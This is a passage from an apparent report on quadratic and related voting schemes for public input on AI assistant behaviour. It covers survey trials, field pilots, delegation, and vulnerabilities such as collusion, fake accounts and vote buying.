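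Equal credits don't give people equal numbers of votes. With 100 credits, a person who cares about one question casts 10 votes. Someone who spreads the credits evenly over four questions casts 5 on each, or 20 in total, and someone who spreads them over a hundred casts 100. The person with one overriding concern therefore casts the fewest votes, although she is often the person advocates of quadratic voting want to help. She still has more influence on her question than if she had spread her credits. If each additional vote on a question didn't take more credits than the last, votes would no longer be proportional to intensity.

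*Voting Squared* (2015) argues that quadratic voting would make democracy more equitable by preventing a majority with weak preferences from overriding a minority with strong ones. It contrasts this with supermajority rules, weighted votes and rights enforced by judges, which it blames for gridlock and corruption. Georgescu and colleagues likewise see it as a strength that an option can lose even if at least half the voters rank it first. Someone who thinks decisions get their legitimacy from majority rule would see this as a defect.

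Rights also protect a minority no matter how many credits it spends, which quadratic voting can't do. The thirty lose if they spend only 16 credits each, and they would lose badly if the seventy cared as much as they do. If the developer believes that the assistant must never withhold emergency advice, it should settle that before the vote.

### Cumulative and storable votes

Cumulative voting, which shareholders often use to elect company boards, also lets people concentrate their influence. Each person has a fixed number of votes and can divide them among candidates or give them all to one. Every vote for a candidate uses up the same share of that budget, whether it is the first or the tenth. Ford notes that a minority can win a board seat this way by putting all its votes on one candidate.

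When people use cumulative votes on several separate questions, each additional vote uses the same amount of their budget, so their ballots show which question matters most to them but not by how much. Take the patient whose values are 800 for medicine and 600 for politics. If her votes are equally likely to matter on both questions, each vote does more for her on the medical one, so she should put all of them there. Someone with values of 800 and 10 should do the same.

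People who divide their votes honestly would give more information but would lose influence over the question they care about most. Quadratic voting removes that conflict in theory, because the patient's first few votes on politics use little of her budget compared with her ninth vote on medicine.

Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, let people save a vote they don't use on one decision for a later one. A patient could skip this month's question about pictures and cast two votes on medicine next month. Each stored vote counts as one, so a second vote on the same decision uses no more of a voter's budget than the first. Voters also have to guess what will come up later, and a developer that controls the timetable could wait until its opponents had used up their votes.

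### When informed voters hold back

Lalley and Weyl present quadratic voting as a way to account for what people know as well as how strongly they feel. Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, in *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, dispute this for questions on which voters share the same interests. They find that a quadratic price can produce worse decisions than a linear one, because it can discourage well-informed voters from buying enough votes to express what they know.

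Their simplest model has two voters. Suppose a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time must choose between the two warning texts. Each gains 10 if the better text wins. Votes are costly, and a tie counts as a wrong decision.

If the user has cast one vote and the pharmacist none, the decision is right 60% of the time. She could outvote him with two votes, raising the chance to 90%, which is worth 3 to her. Two votes cost 2 at the linear price and 4 at the quadratic price, so she outvotes him only under the linear price. The user has no reason to withdraw his vote, since the decision would be wrong if nobody voted. The quadratic price can therefore lead to a bad outcome, but it doesn't have to, because both rules also have a better equilibrium in which only the pharmacist votes.

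This result depends heavily on how ties are settled. If a coin toss settled them, the pharmacist could match the user's single vote at a cost of 1. The decision would then be right 75% of the time, an improvement worth 1.5 to her, so she would vote under either price. In their online appendix, Benhaim and colleagues claim that the quadratic price can still do worse when ties are equally likely to go right or wrong. But their proof leaves out the option of matching the other person's vote, which they included one step earlier. With the figures above, the problem does remain if only one tie in five goes the right way.

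They also find that, in a group of three, costly votes can improve on one vote each only if the best-informed person is right more often than a majority of the three. When all three are equally well informed, neither price can do better than one vote each.

With voice credits, voting on the warning text wouldn't cost the pharmacist money, but it would leave her fewer votes for other questions. Suppose she knows which warning text works and also has strong views on how blunt the assistant should be. Each credit she uses on the warning text reduces her say on bluntness. A user who cares only about warnings can outvote her, even if he knows little about them.

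Letting people choose the weight of their vote at no cost can work much better on common-interest questions. *Weighting Votes, Rule Complexity and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, 2023) models a vote in which everyone picks a weight between zero and one full vote. There is an equilibrium in which the group makes the best possible use of everyone's information. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, each person's weight in that equilibrium is proportional to log(p/(1−p)), where p is now her chance of being right. When the best-informed possible voter is right 95% of the time and uses a full vote, someone who is right 75% of the time uses about 0.37 of a vote, and someone right 55% of the time uses about 0.07.

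Nobody has a reason to exaggerate in this model, because everyone wants the same result and overstating one's confidence would make it less likely. But on a value question, each person would use the maximum. Bouton and colleagues also show that if people can share their information before voting, an ordinary majority vote does just as well. For the warning texts, publishing the pharmacists' evidence before the vote may therefore be better than designing a new ballot.

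When a question mixes facts with values, a developer might want to collect people's predictions and preferences separately. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) proposes a two-stage mechanism in which people first bet on the effects of each option, for instance through a prediction market, and then express what they want through a method related to quadratic voting. On the medical question, they could bet on how many wrong doses each rule would lead to, and then vote on the rules.

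The mechanism is designed to maximize the sum of the predicted effects and the participants' own gains and losses. Someone must therefore decide how much one wrong dose counts against the convenience of getting an answer, which is a value question. The developer would also need a reliable count of wrong doses to settle the bets, but patients may never report them.

### Delegating credits

A public could also combine the two schemes by letting people delegate their credits. Suppose 25 users each have 100 credits and delegate them all to one pharmacist, who spends everything on the medical question. If the system pools the credits in one account, 2,500 credits buy √2,500 = 50 votes. If it counts each user's account separately, each account's 100 credits buy 10 votes, for a total of 250.

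Under quadratic voting, the total number of votes depends on whether the system adds up the credits before or after taking the square root. Cumulative ballots don't have this problem, since 25 people with 100 votes each have 2,500 votes whether or not the system pools them. Ford describes a voter who delegates to three organisations in the ratio 2:1:1. A candidate supported by all three receives her whole vote, and one supported only by the second receives a quarter of it.

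Pooling has some appeal because the pharmacist is a single decision-maker, and the rising price of votes should make it hard for any one person to dominate a question. Pooling would also restrain super-voters, since a delegate with 10,000 delegators could cast 1,000 votes instead of 100,000.

But pooling takes that power from the delegators. Each of the 25 could have cast 10 votes on the medical question but now contributes only 2. With 10,000 delegators, each would contribute a tenth of a vote. People would lose influence because strangers trusted the same pharmacist. They could also easily avoid this loss by copying the pharmacist's published ballot or by delegating to 25 different people who had agreed to vote the same way.

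Counting each account separately treats delegators and people who vote for themselves equally. Ford's proposal for delegation also takes square roots for each voter, but applies them to the shares of a vote that the voter gives to different delegates. If a user splits her vote equally between two delegates, each gets 71% of what a single delegate would have received, or 141% in total. If she names four, each gets 50%, or 200% in total. Ford intends this to reward voters for spreading power. To match the combined voting power of a coalition of four whose supporters split their votes evenly, a celebrity whose supporters name nobody else would need twice as many supporters.

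The reward for splitting credits among delegates is easy to exploit when the delegates agree. A user could double her influence on medical advice by naming four pharmacists who all support the permissive rule instead of one. The system could prevent this by adding up the credits her delegates spend on the same option, then taking the square root once. Four pharmacists spending 25 credits each would then buy her 10 votes, the same as one pharmacist spending 100.

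Even with separate accounts, the votes can misrepresent how much the delegators care. The pharmacist puts all 2,500 credits into medicine because she cares about it, so the 250 votes reflect her intensity multiplied by 25. If her delegators have only a mild interest in medicine, each of them still appears to care as much as the patient who spends her entire budget there.

It would be better for delegators to divide their own credits among the questions and let the delegate choose only which side to support. A user who sets aside 16 credits for medicine would give the pharmacist 4 votes to cast, and 25 such users would give her 100. Ford suggests a similar scheme in which people rate the importance of a few topics and the system adjusts their voting weight in each.

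This separates how much the delegator cares from what the delegate knows, but it gives some work back to people who delegated to avoid it. They may also misjudge what matters to them, as Ford warns. A pharmacist, for example, may know better than her delegators which decisions could harm them. The developer could let her recommend how to divide their budgets and leave them free to change it, though many would probably accept her recommendation without looking at it.

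The word "quadratic" sometimes refers to a different calculation. *Universally Composable On-Chain Quadratic Voting for Liquid Democracy*, a voting protocol for blockchain communities, defines a voter's power as the square root of her stake and has her divide it among projects. A holder of 100 tokens has 10 votes, or 2.5 on each of four projects. With 100 voice credits under ordinary quadratic voting, she could cast 5 on each. The protocol's rule reduces the advantage of large holders, but each extra vote for a project uses the same amount of voting power as the one before, so the rule lacks the feature meant to measure intensity.

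## What people do with quadratic votes in trials

In theory, a patient who cares more about medical advice than about pictures will cast more votes on medical advice. To check whether people do this, researchers need a second measure of how much each person cares. They have used requests for information, donations, letters to politicians and points on a separate scale. All of these are imperfect. For example, a donation also depends on how much money someone has, and ticking a box takes almost no effort.

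Most of the trials were surveys in which no decision depended on the answers. They show how well quadratic votes measure preference intensity, but not how people would vote if the result mattered.

### Votes compared with ratings

The usual way to ask how strongly people feel about proposals is a Likert scale, on which they rate each one from, for example, "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". Someone can give every proposal the top rating, because rating one highly doesn't limit how they rate the others.

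In *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues compared Likert surveys with quadratic voting on ten policy proposals, including a ban on abortion and a higher minimum wage. They drew 4,850 registered voters from a commercial American survey panel and randomly assigned them to three groups. Of these, 1,095 people completed a seven-point Likert survey, 1,048 completed a quadratic survey in which each person had 100 credits to spend, and 1,055 completed both. Afterwards, everyone could tick the issues they wanted to know how to take action on.

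People who gave a proposal the top Likert rating asked for this information 42.3% of the time, and those who cast three or more quadratic votes for a proposal asked 42.8% of the time. The figures are close partly because Quarfoot and colleagues chose the three-vote cut-off to capture about the same share of answers as the top rating.

People who cast four or more votes were more likely to ask for information than those who cast three, but the Likert scale puts them all in one category. Quadratic votes therefore helped to distinguish between people who all claimed to care a lot, though asking for information did not commit them to doing anything.

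Quarfoot and colleagues also report that the quadratic survey made people's answers more moderate. Among those who took both surveys, 13.1% gave strong answers on at least eight of the ten proposals on the Likert scale, but only 7.2% did so with credits. The drop doesn't show that voters are less divided than their ratings suggest, because a budget limits extreme answers whatever people think. With 100 credits, a voter can buy four votes on at most six proposals.

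### Votes compared with behaviour

In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) used more demanding tests. In October 2018 they surveyed 3,551 people from a panel designed to represent the American population. One group gave their views on ten issues using a Likert scale, a second also rated each issue's personal importance, and a third divided 100 credits among the same issues.

Respondents then learned that 40 of them would win $100, and chose how much of it to give to an advocacy group if they won. They could pick one of four groups, which campaigned for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of the respondents took part again. They could write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and could change a payment to a stranger after learning that he opposed gun control and supported immigration.

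To compare the three methods, Cavaillé and colleagues rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured how much behaviour differed between the two ends. For donations to the gun groups, the difference was 0.59 standard deviations larger with quadratic votes than with Likert ratings. The standard deviation measures how much donations varied from person to person. Quadratic votes also did significantly better on donations to the immigration groups.

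On the four measures from the second round, the quadratic estimates were at least twice the Likert ones. Adding the importance question raised the Likert estimates by at most half, and none of these improvements was statistically significant. But the second round was too small to rule out chance as the reason quadratic votes did better than Likert ratings combined with the importance question.

These figures make the advantage look larger than it would be for a typical voter. Seven votes on one issue take 49 of the 100 credits, so few people go that far, whereas many choose the top Likert rating. The comparison is therefore between a small, committed group and a large, mixed one. Quadratic votes are useful for finding the people who care most, but the figures don't show that they predict everyone's behaviour twice as well. Cavaillé and colleagues report that the noise in the answers grew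 along with the signal.

The researchers discovered too late that they couldn't use tax-exempt research funds for political purposes, so they paid the winners the full $100 and gave the advocacy groups nothing. Respondents did not know this when they chose, so their choices still show what they were willing to give up.

People with more at stake seem to cast more votes, as advocates of quadratic voting hope. On the Likert scale, most men and women strongly supported equal pay, which hid any difference in how much they cared. When people voted with credits, the share of women among voters rose steadily with the number of votes cast for equal pay. Support for paid parental leave was similarly related to whether people had young children or planned to have a child.

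In *I can show what I really like* (2021), Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues ran two randomised experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, one on public opinion and one on the kind of user study that software designers run. They checked answers about public causes against people's donations. Quadratic votes matched people's choices better than Likert ratings did when people had enough credits. With four credits, for example, a voter who spends them all can only cast one vote on each of four questions or two votes on one.

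Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), the research group behind these experiments, says a Likert scale with more points wouldn't solve the problem because people would still not have to choose between issues. But any fixed budget makes people choose. Cavaillé and colleagues say they don't know how much of the improvement came from making people consider the issues together and how much from the quadratic price, and they suggest testing a linear price next. Until someone separates the two effects, the results support giving people a budget more than they support squaring the price.

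### Four propositions in California

A survey can measure the intensity of people's preferences well without changing which side wins. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) examined who won, using four propositions that campaigners were preparing for California's November 2016 ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, teachers' tenure, public votes on large bonds, and whether police must report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities.

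Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Mechanical Turk and kept 619 after removing unusable answers. Each person said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions by importance. A random half then received one bonus vote to add to any proposition, a simple form of storable votes, and the rest received a simplified quadratic ballot. Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation working in favour of any proposition that passed, so the choices had some consequences.

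The quadratic ballot let people choose one of four sets of votes:

- four votes worth 1 each
- three votes worth 1.2 each
- two votes worth 1.5 each
- one vote worth 2.

An exact quadratic rule with four credits would give votes worth 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2. The approximation is close to this, and voters don't have to square anything.

People's choices roughly followed their points. In the group with the bonus vote, 74% used it on the proposition they had rated most important. With the quadratic ballot, people usually put their votes on the propositions they cared about most, but concentrated them too much. Given their points, the single heavy vote was the best choice for 24% of them, but 40% chose it.

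None of the four results changed under either method. The immigration proposition came closest to changing, losing by 136 votes to 130 when everyone in the quadratic group had one vote and by 124.6 to 124.4 with quadratic votes.

Since each group produced only one set of results, Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 further elections for each method by drawing people at random from the group, along with their preferences and votes. They scored the outcomes on a scale where 0% is as good as tossing a coin and 100% means that the side with more points wins every time. They also pooled the two groups to compare the methods on the same people:

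| | Storable votes, own group | Quadratic votes, own group | Storable votes, pooled | Quadratic votes, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections in which a minority won at least one proposition | 35% | 30% | 18% | 34% |
| Score under majority voting | 71% | 94% | 89% | 89% |
| Score under the new method | 85% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Share of elections with a minority win in which welfare fell | 11% | 31% | 14% | 13% |

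These figures are averages over several assumptions about how people vote, from the choices they actually made to the ones theory recommends. With their actual choices, welfare fell in 28% of the elections the minority won under storable votes and 36% of those it won under quadratic votes, so a minority win does not always improve welfare. Sometimes the minority won although the majority had more points on its side.

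No difference in score within a group was statistically significant. Majority voting already scored 94% in the quadratic group, which left little room for improvement. Most of the minority wins probably came from the immigration proposition, where the sides were so close that a slightly different set of voters could change the result. A developer whose questions all had large majorities would see fewer minority wins.

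Everyone had the same number of points, as with voice credits, so the points can't show who has more at stake overall. The simulations therefore can't test whether quadratic voting helps people with more at stake.

Casella and Sanchez found that the quadratic ballot worked better when each person also had to cast an ordinary vote on every proposition. This offset people's tendency to put too much weight on one issue. A developer could do the same, but the ballot would be longer and more complicated.

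### Time, arithmetic and long lists

Quadratic ballots take more work than ratings. In the survey by Quarfoot and colleagues, people spent an average of 132 seconds voting with credits, compared with 102 seconds giving ratings. The quadratic group also watched a 90-second introduction. Cavaillé and colleagues used a 90-second video too, but apart from the video, their quadratic survey took about as long as the Likert survey with the importance question.

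People using credits revised their answers about five times, compared with once on the Likert scale. Quarfoot and colleagues see this as a sign of careful thought. Some of the revising was probably budgeting, since 3.5 of the five revisions made a vote stronger, and many people tried to use all their credits.

Squaring the votes makes it awkward to use every credit. Someone with 100 credits who casts seven votes on each of two issues has used 98. She can use the remaining two to cast one vote on each of two other issues, on which she may have no opinion. Quarfoot and colleagues found that people gave zero votes to fewer issues than expected, and suspect that they were using up leftover credits. They suggest allowing fractions of a vote or letting people save credits for later. The stray votes would mostly cancel out in a large public if they went in random directions, but not if people tended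 to spend leftovers on the first issue they saw or to vote in favour by default.

The extra work drove away only a few people. Cavaillé and colleagues found that 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic survey and 1% out of the others. The gap was smaller in the survey by Quarfoot and colleagues, which 65% of people finished with credits and 68% with ratings. Those who finished scored the experience 7.9 out of 10 with credits and 8.5 with ratings. Some complained that the rising price of extra votes stopped them from showing how they felt, though the price rises to make people choose.

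All these surveys had only ten questions. A voter comparing 6 options has 15 pairs to consider, and one comparing 24 has 276. A longer list also makes the answers coarser if the credit budget stays the same. With 100 credits spread evenly, a voter can cast about four votes on each of 6 options but only about two on each of 24.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Organize, Then Vote* that this mental effort has held back the use of quadratic surveys. In their interface, people first sort the options into categories, then vote with the options still grouped. A menu beside each option shows how many credits each number of votes would use, and a box shows the credits remaining, so people don't have to do the arithmetic.

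Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Identifying Preferences Is Harder Than You Think* (2025) describes a laboratory test of this design on 40 people. Half used the new interface and half used a standard single page, with either 6 or 24 public priorities such as education and healthcare. Participants then completed a standard questionnaire on mental effort. Each combination of interface and number of priorities had about ten people, enough to find serious problems with a design but too few to estimate how many users of an AI assistant would give up.

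People may also want both simplicity and expressiveness. In *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), respondents who tried both a ranked and a cumulative ballot rated the cumulative one 7.6 out of 10 for expressing their preferences and the ranked one 6.1, and 75% preferred the cumulative ballot. But when asked where they stood between a complex, accurate method and a simple, less accurate one, they leaned towards the simple one. A cumulative ballot involves no squaring, so their approval may not extend to quadratic voting.

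### Legislators, hackathons and a city council

Outside surveys, organisations have used quadratic voting to set priorities and choose winners. Gitcoin, a funding platform that uses a related formula to support software projects, briefly describes two government cases.

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank spending bills competing for limited money. Every legislator received the same number of credits and voted anonymously online. The House has 65 members from all parties, so at most a few dozen people voted. In January 2024, a court ruled that the anonymous ballots conflicted with the state's open meetings law.

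Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon is a yearly competition for teams that build technology for public purposes. Judges and members of the public choose the winners by dividing voice credits among the teams through Join, the government's online platform for public participation. According to Gitcoin, this method replaced a conventional judging process that tended to favour consensus choices.

Neither case had a control group, so neither shows whether credits changed the outcome. The Colorado Democrats didn't also rank the same bills with an ordinary vote, and the hackathon didn't also have a conventional jury judge the same entries. The winning bill already polled extremely well, as readers of Marginal Revolution's blog post *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019) pointed out, so a show of hands might have picked it too.

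Both electorates also differ from the general public. Legislators know the bills and bargain with one another as part of their job. The hackathon's public voters chose to take part in a technology competition, so they resemble the users who would answer an AI developer's questions more than legislators do. However, choosing a team to win a prize doesn't harm the people who voted for another team.

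RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* describes a vote on small spending proposals in Harlem and concludes that the method is secure and practical for local government. RadicalxChange promotes quadratic voting and hoped to run more such projects. The first proposal on its list of results received 136 votes and $1,000. Readers can't tell from that total how many people supported the proposal, because 136 quadratic votes could come from 136 people casting one each or from 34 people casting four each. An AI developer using this method would need to publish the number of voters as well as the number of votes.

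A pilot in Brisbane, Australia, did compare quadratic surveys with Likert surveys. *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, by Bassetti, Chen and Dias, examines whether city councillors follow public opinion more closely when they know how much people care. The researchers randomly assigned suburbs to one of the two surveys and sent councillors a summary of the results. They expected to observe 26 councillors, each voting on ten items.

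Councillors' votes tracked citizens' preferences about equally closely in both groups. With both measured from 0 to 1, councillors' support rose by about 0.74 for each one-point rise in citizens' support in the quadratic group, and by 0.71 in the Likert group. With so few councillors, the pilot could easily have missed a real difference. Bassetti and colleagues acknowledge that councillors may also have followed their party or ignored the summaries. If so, better information about the intensity of citizens' preferences would not have changed their votes.

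### From paid panels to a public of millions

Of these trials, only those in the Inclusive.AI project asked about AI. Most of the good evidence comes from people who were paid to answer, whereas a developer that opens a vote to a million users will get votes only from those who choose to take part.

Even a small increase in dropout could matter. In the invented case, the strict rule on medical advice won by 4,000 votes out of 80,000. The extra five percentage points of dropout that Cavaillé and colleagues measured would remove 4,000 of those voters. They found no sign that dropout varied by party or ideology, so the losses would probably fall on both sides. But their respondents were members of a survey panel, and unpaid users voting on a phone may give up more often. If patients were more tired, or older users less comfortable with the interface, the vote would lose some of the people it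 was meant to include.

Payment also brings in people with mild opinions. Paid panelists answer all ten questions whether or not they care, which gives researchers the full range from indifference to passion. Many volunteers would come because of one question and spend all their credits on it, so the credits would not separate those who care a great deal from those who care somewhat. The people who would have cast one or two votes would mostly be missing. A larger turnout would reduce random error but not this bias.

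The surveys also asked about subjects such as guns and abortion, on which American parties have taught their supporters what to say. Many people therefore choose the ends of a Likert scale, and credits help to separate them. Cavaillé and colleagues think a Likert scale with an importance question may be enough for less politicised issues. How blunt an assistant should be is probably a less politicised issue, so quadratic voting may help less there than it did on gun control.

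Most respondents also had no reason to vote strategically. If the developer promised to follow the result, people would start asking which questions were close, and campaigners would tell them where to put their credits. The Californians concentrated their votes too much even when only a $250 donation was at stake.

The finding that people with a personal stake cast more votes is the most likely to carry over, because it appeared on several different issues and doesn't require anyone to think about strategy. Quadratic voting's advantage over ratings could easily be smaller or disappear.

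A developer could find out without much expense by paying a random sample of its users to take part alongside the open vote, giving half of them voice credits and the other half an ordinary ballot with a question about importance. Comparing the two halves would show whether the credits changed any result. Comparing the paid users who had credits with the volunteers would show how much the results depended on who chose to take part.

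## Collusion, vote buying and fake accounts

In the trials of quadratic voting, people divided their credits alone. In an open vote on AI behaviour they could talk to one another first, and they would have a reason to, because each extra vote on a question uses more credits than the last. A person's first vote on the medical question uses 1 credit, while their tenth uses 19. If a patient has cast nine votes, the next one therefore takes far fewer credits if it comes from someone who has cast none.

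### The gain from sharing credits

Suppose four users have 100 credits each. One cares only about medical advice, one only about politics, one only about pictures and one only about bluntness. If they act alone, each spends all her credits on her own question and casts 10 votes there. If they agree to help one another, each spends 25 credits on every question, which buys 5 votes on each. Each question then gets 20 votes from the group instead of 10, all for the side preferred by the member who cares about it.

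In general, n people with B credits each would cast √B votes on their own questions if they acted alone. If they share, each puts B/n credits on every question, and the group casts

n × √(B/n) = √n × √B

votes on each. The gain is the square root of the group's size, so four people double their influence and a hundred people multiply it by ten.

This gain comes from the quadratic rule. With cumulative votes, every question would get 100 votes whether the four each put 100 on their own question or 25 on each of the four. Ordinary ballots, with one vote per question, do reward trading. If each of the four would otherwise have left the other three questions blank, voting for one another's side raises their total on each question from one vote to four. Quadratic voting is therefore more open to trading than a cumulative ballot, but not clearly worse than one vote per question.

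Smaller deals also save credits. Suppose a patient casts 9 votes on medicine and 1 on pictures, and another user does the reverse, so that each uses 82 credits. If they swap one vote, each casts 8 and 2 and uses 68. Both questions still get 10 votes, and each person saves 14 credits. Opponents can also save credits by cancelling votes. If one person has 5 votes for the permissive rule and another has 3 for the strict one, each can withdraw 3 votes. The margin stays the same, but the first person saves 21 credits and the second saves 9. Georgescu and colleagues prove that this kind of cancelling always works when a group contains votes for and against the same option, and they expect chances to swap votes in almost any real electorate.

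These gains would cancel out if everybody belonged to a group of the same size, but people with no group to join lose out.

Each member of a group also has a reason to cheat. If one of the four breaks the agreement and spends all her credits on her own question, it gets 10 + 3 × 5 = 25 votes, while the others' questions drop to 15 each. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) argues that two voters who can each gain a factor of √2 by colluding are more likely to keep their agreement if they expect to vote together again. It recommends changing the voters often. A developer could do that by inviting a new sample of users for each vote, but would then lose the standing delegations that build up over time.

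### One person with many accounts

In a fake-account (Sybil) attack, one person votes through several identities. The damage depends on whether each new account brings new credits. If she must split one budget among k accounts, her votes on a question are multiplied by only √k, as they are for a group. If every account receives 100 credits, each can cast 10 votes on one question, so k accounts give her 10k votes.

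| Accounts | Votes from one shared budget of 100 credits | Votes with 100 credits per account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 | 50 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

An AI developer that gives credits to every account would face the larger gain. Fake accounts also corrupt an ordinary ballot, but quadratic voting can make each fake account more harmful. In the invented case, the strict rule won by 4,000 votes, so 4,001 fake accounts could reverse an ordinary vote. If a quadratic ballot has four questions and the 80,000 real users spread their credits evenly, each user casts 5 votes per question and the strict rule leads by 20,000 votes. An attacker who cares only about medicine can cast 10 votes from each fake account by spending all its credits on that question, so 2,001 fake accounts are enough to reverse the result.

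Token holders gain less from extra accounts, because splitting tokens among accounts doesn't create more tokens. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies DAOs in which an account's voting power is the square root of the tokens it holds. It examines whether the fees for opening and using blockchain accounts would deter people from splitting their tokens.

Suppose each account costs 1 token in fees. A holder with 10,000 tokens has about 100 votes if she keeps them in one account. She gets the most votes, 5,000, by opening 5,000 accounts with 1 token in each. If the fee rises to 4 tokens, she can still get 2,500 votes by opening 1,250 accounts with 4 tokens in each. With twice as many tokens, she would have twice as many votes under either fee. Bennett and colleagues prove that such fees lower the number of votes per token but can't stop votes from growing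 in proportion to wealth, which the square root was supposed to prevent.

They then replayed the ten most recent finished proposals in each of five DAOs as if the square-root rule had applied. On Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, matching all the votes cast would take about $303 million in tokens under one vote per token. Under the square-root rule, it would take about $75,000 in tokens and fees, spread across many accounts. The same $75,000 in a single account would provide only 0.4% of the votes needed.

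These figures assume that everyone else keeps their tokens in one account and votes as before. If a DAO adopted the rule, other large holders would probably split their tokens too, and a visible attack might prompt more people to vote against it. The replay therefore shows how much the rule disadvantages people who don't split their tokens, but it doesn't estimate the cost of an actual takeover.

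An AI company's public vote would be easier to attack in one respect, because an email address costs less than a blockchain fee. Organised groups would also have an advantage even without fake accounts. The six thousand patients in the invented case might share a forum, and a company that sells a rival medical service can tell its staff how to vote, while the 42,000 people who mildly prefer the strict rule have probably never met.

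### Campaigning and collusion

A patients' association might email its members before the vote and ask them to put half their credits on medical advice. Most people would call that campaigning. The association might also agree to trade support with a group that cares about politics, as parties in parliaments often do. Most people would call it corruption if the association paid members for their votes or threatened them.

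The ballots can look the same in all these cases. The four traders each cast 5 votes on every question. Four people who shared the same opinions and cared equally about all four questions would cast the same ballots without any deal. A formula that uses only the ballots therefore can't penalize the traders without penalizing the others.

*Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) concludes that collusion seems impossible to avoid in voting, and compares it to forming a political party. More information about voters helps only a little, because records of friendships or shared memberships show that people could have coordinated, but not whether one of them paid the others. A voting formula can limit the damage but can't identify who colluded, so a developer would also need rules about conduct, such as bans on buying votes and holding second accounts, and somebody to investigate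 breaches.

### Does a large electorate protect itself?

In 2017, Weyl argued that quadratic voting can withstand a good deal of collusion if enough people vote. As Georgescu and colleagues summarise his analysis, a coalition that wants the best total outcome for its members would have each cast the group's average vote, as the four traders do. To keep the option with the higher total value from winning, the coalition must be large compared with the electorate. Georgescu and colleagues use the square root of the population as an example, which for California would be about 6,200 people, and they doubt that so many could coordinate.

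For a vote among 80,000 users, the square root is only 283, and one forum post can reach that many people. If 283 users put all their credits on medicine, they would cast 2,830 votes. That could decide a near-tie, but it is far less than the strict rule's lead of 20,000 in the four-question example. Weyl's argument is therefore reassuring when one side is well ahead.

The difficulty of coordination protects the public less when fake accounts are easy to create, because a coalition of 283 accounts might be one person, who has no trouble coordinating and no reason to cheat herself. The protection is also uneven, since a campaign that already has a mailing list and a common cause has done most of its organizing before the developer announces the vote.

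### Buying votes

Quadratic voting lets users sell a few votes while giving up little of their own influence. A user with 100 credits who cares only about politics can cast 10 votes on it. If someone pays her to cast one vote on medicine, she uses 1 credit and can still cast 9.95 votes on politics, if the system allows fractions. A thousand such sellers would cast 1,000 votes on medicine using 1,000 credits in total. A hundred patients would have to use their whole budgets, 10,000 credits in total, to cast as many.

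A buyer also needs to know that the sellers voted as agreed. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that secret ballots, criminal penalties and the difficulty of organising thousands of sellers make large-scale bribery unlikely in ordinary elections. In DAOs, a program can check a public vote and pay for it automatically. The paper names Votium as an active marketplace for votes and notes that this trade may be legal. Election law might not cover a company's poll of its users either.

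When votes are delegated, a buyer may need to pay only one delegate. A pharmacist with 5,000 delegators can deliver 5,001 votes without any of them knowing about the payment. Li and Pournaras report that lobbying markets openly sell delegated voting power for individual proposals on Arbitrum, a large blockchain network. Delegates may also face threats. Li and Pournaras cite the American Electoral College in 2016, whose members received organised pressure and death threats over their votes.

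Fábrega and colleagues show that a briber has to win over more people when voting power is spread more evenly. A cap on voting weight, or a system that chooses between two delegates, would therefore offer some protection against corruption as well as honest mistakes.

Hiding delegates' votes would make it harder for a buyer to check that a delegate voted as paid, but it would also prevent delegators from monitoring their delegates. The developer could publish delegates' ballots and keep delegators' names secret. This would protect delegators from pressure, although someone who bribed a delegate could still check the delegate's vote. Since there would be few powerful delegates, the developer could require them to disclose payments and could monitor them more closely than a million users.

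Li and Pournaras describe one way to keep delegators anonymous. Each voter privately passes an anonymous voting credential to her delegate, but the delegations then cannot be audited.

An outsider might also try to increase a favoured delegate's weight by changing parts of the election. Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues found that the best changes are generally easy to compute if each voter approves one delegate, but often computationally hard to find if voters approve several. That difficulty is weak protection, because an attacker doesn't need the best plan to succeed.

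### Gitcoin's funding rounds

Much of the practical experience with these problems comes from quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). People donate their own money to projects, and each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with one $100 donation receives $100, but a project with a hundred $1 donations receives (100 × √1)² = $10,000, and a subsidy pool pays the extra $9,900.

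Quadratic funding differs from quadratic voting in ways that affect fraud. Donors have no fixed budget, and the money goes to many projects instead of deciding one winner. A project's owner can also profit directly. If she split $100 among a hundred fake accounts, she would multiply the project's funding by 100, whereas splitting 100 voting credits the same way would multiply her votes by 10. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* warns that without fraud controls the system would become a "money pump". In a vote on AI behaviour nobody receives a subsidy, so the motive for cheating would have to come from the rule itself, for example because it helped a business.

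Two project owners can also profit by backing each other. Suppose each has $100 and gives $50 to each project. Each project receives (√50 + √50)² = $200, so each owner gains $100. If only one of them keeps the bargain, her project gets $50 and she loses $50. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows that owners can sustain this arrangement when rounds continue indefinitely, because anyone who cheats now may lose support later.

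Gitcoin runs repeated funding rounds. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes how staff first check the projects, and users then donate for a set period. The subsidy pool usually contains between $50,000 and $200,000. Gitcoin scales the subsidies to fit the pool, so a larger subsidy for one project leaves less for the others. Most rounds also cap the share of the pool that one project can receive.

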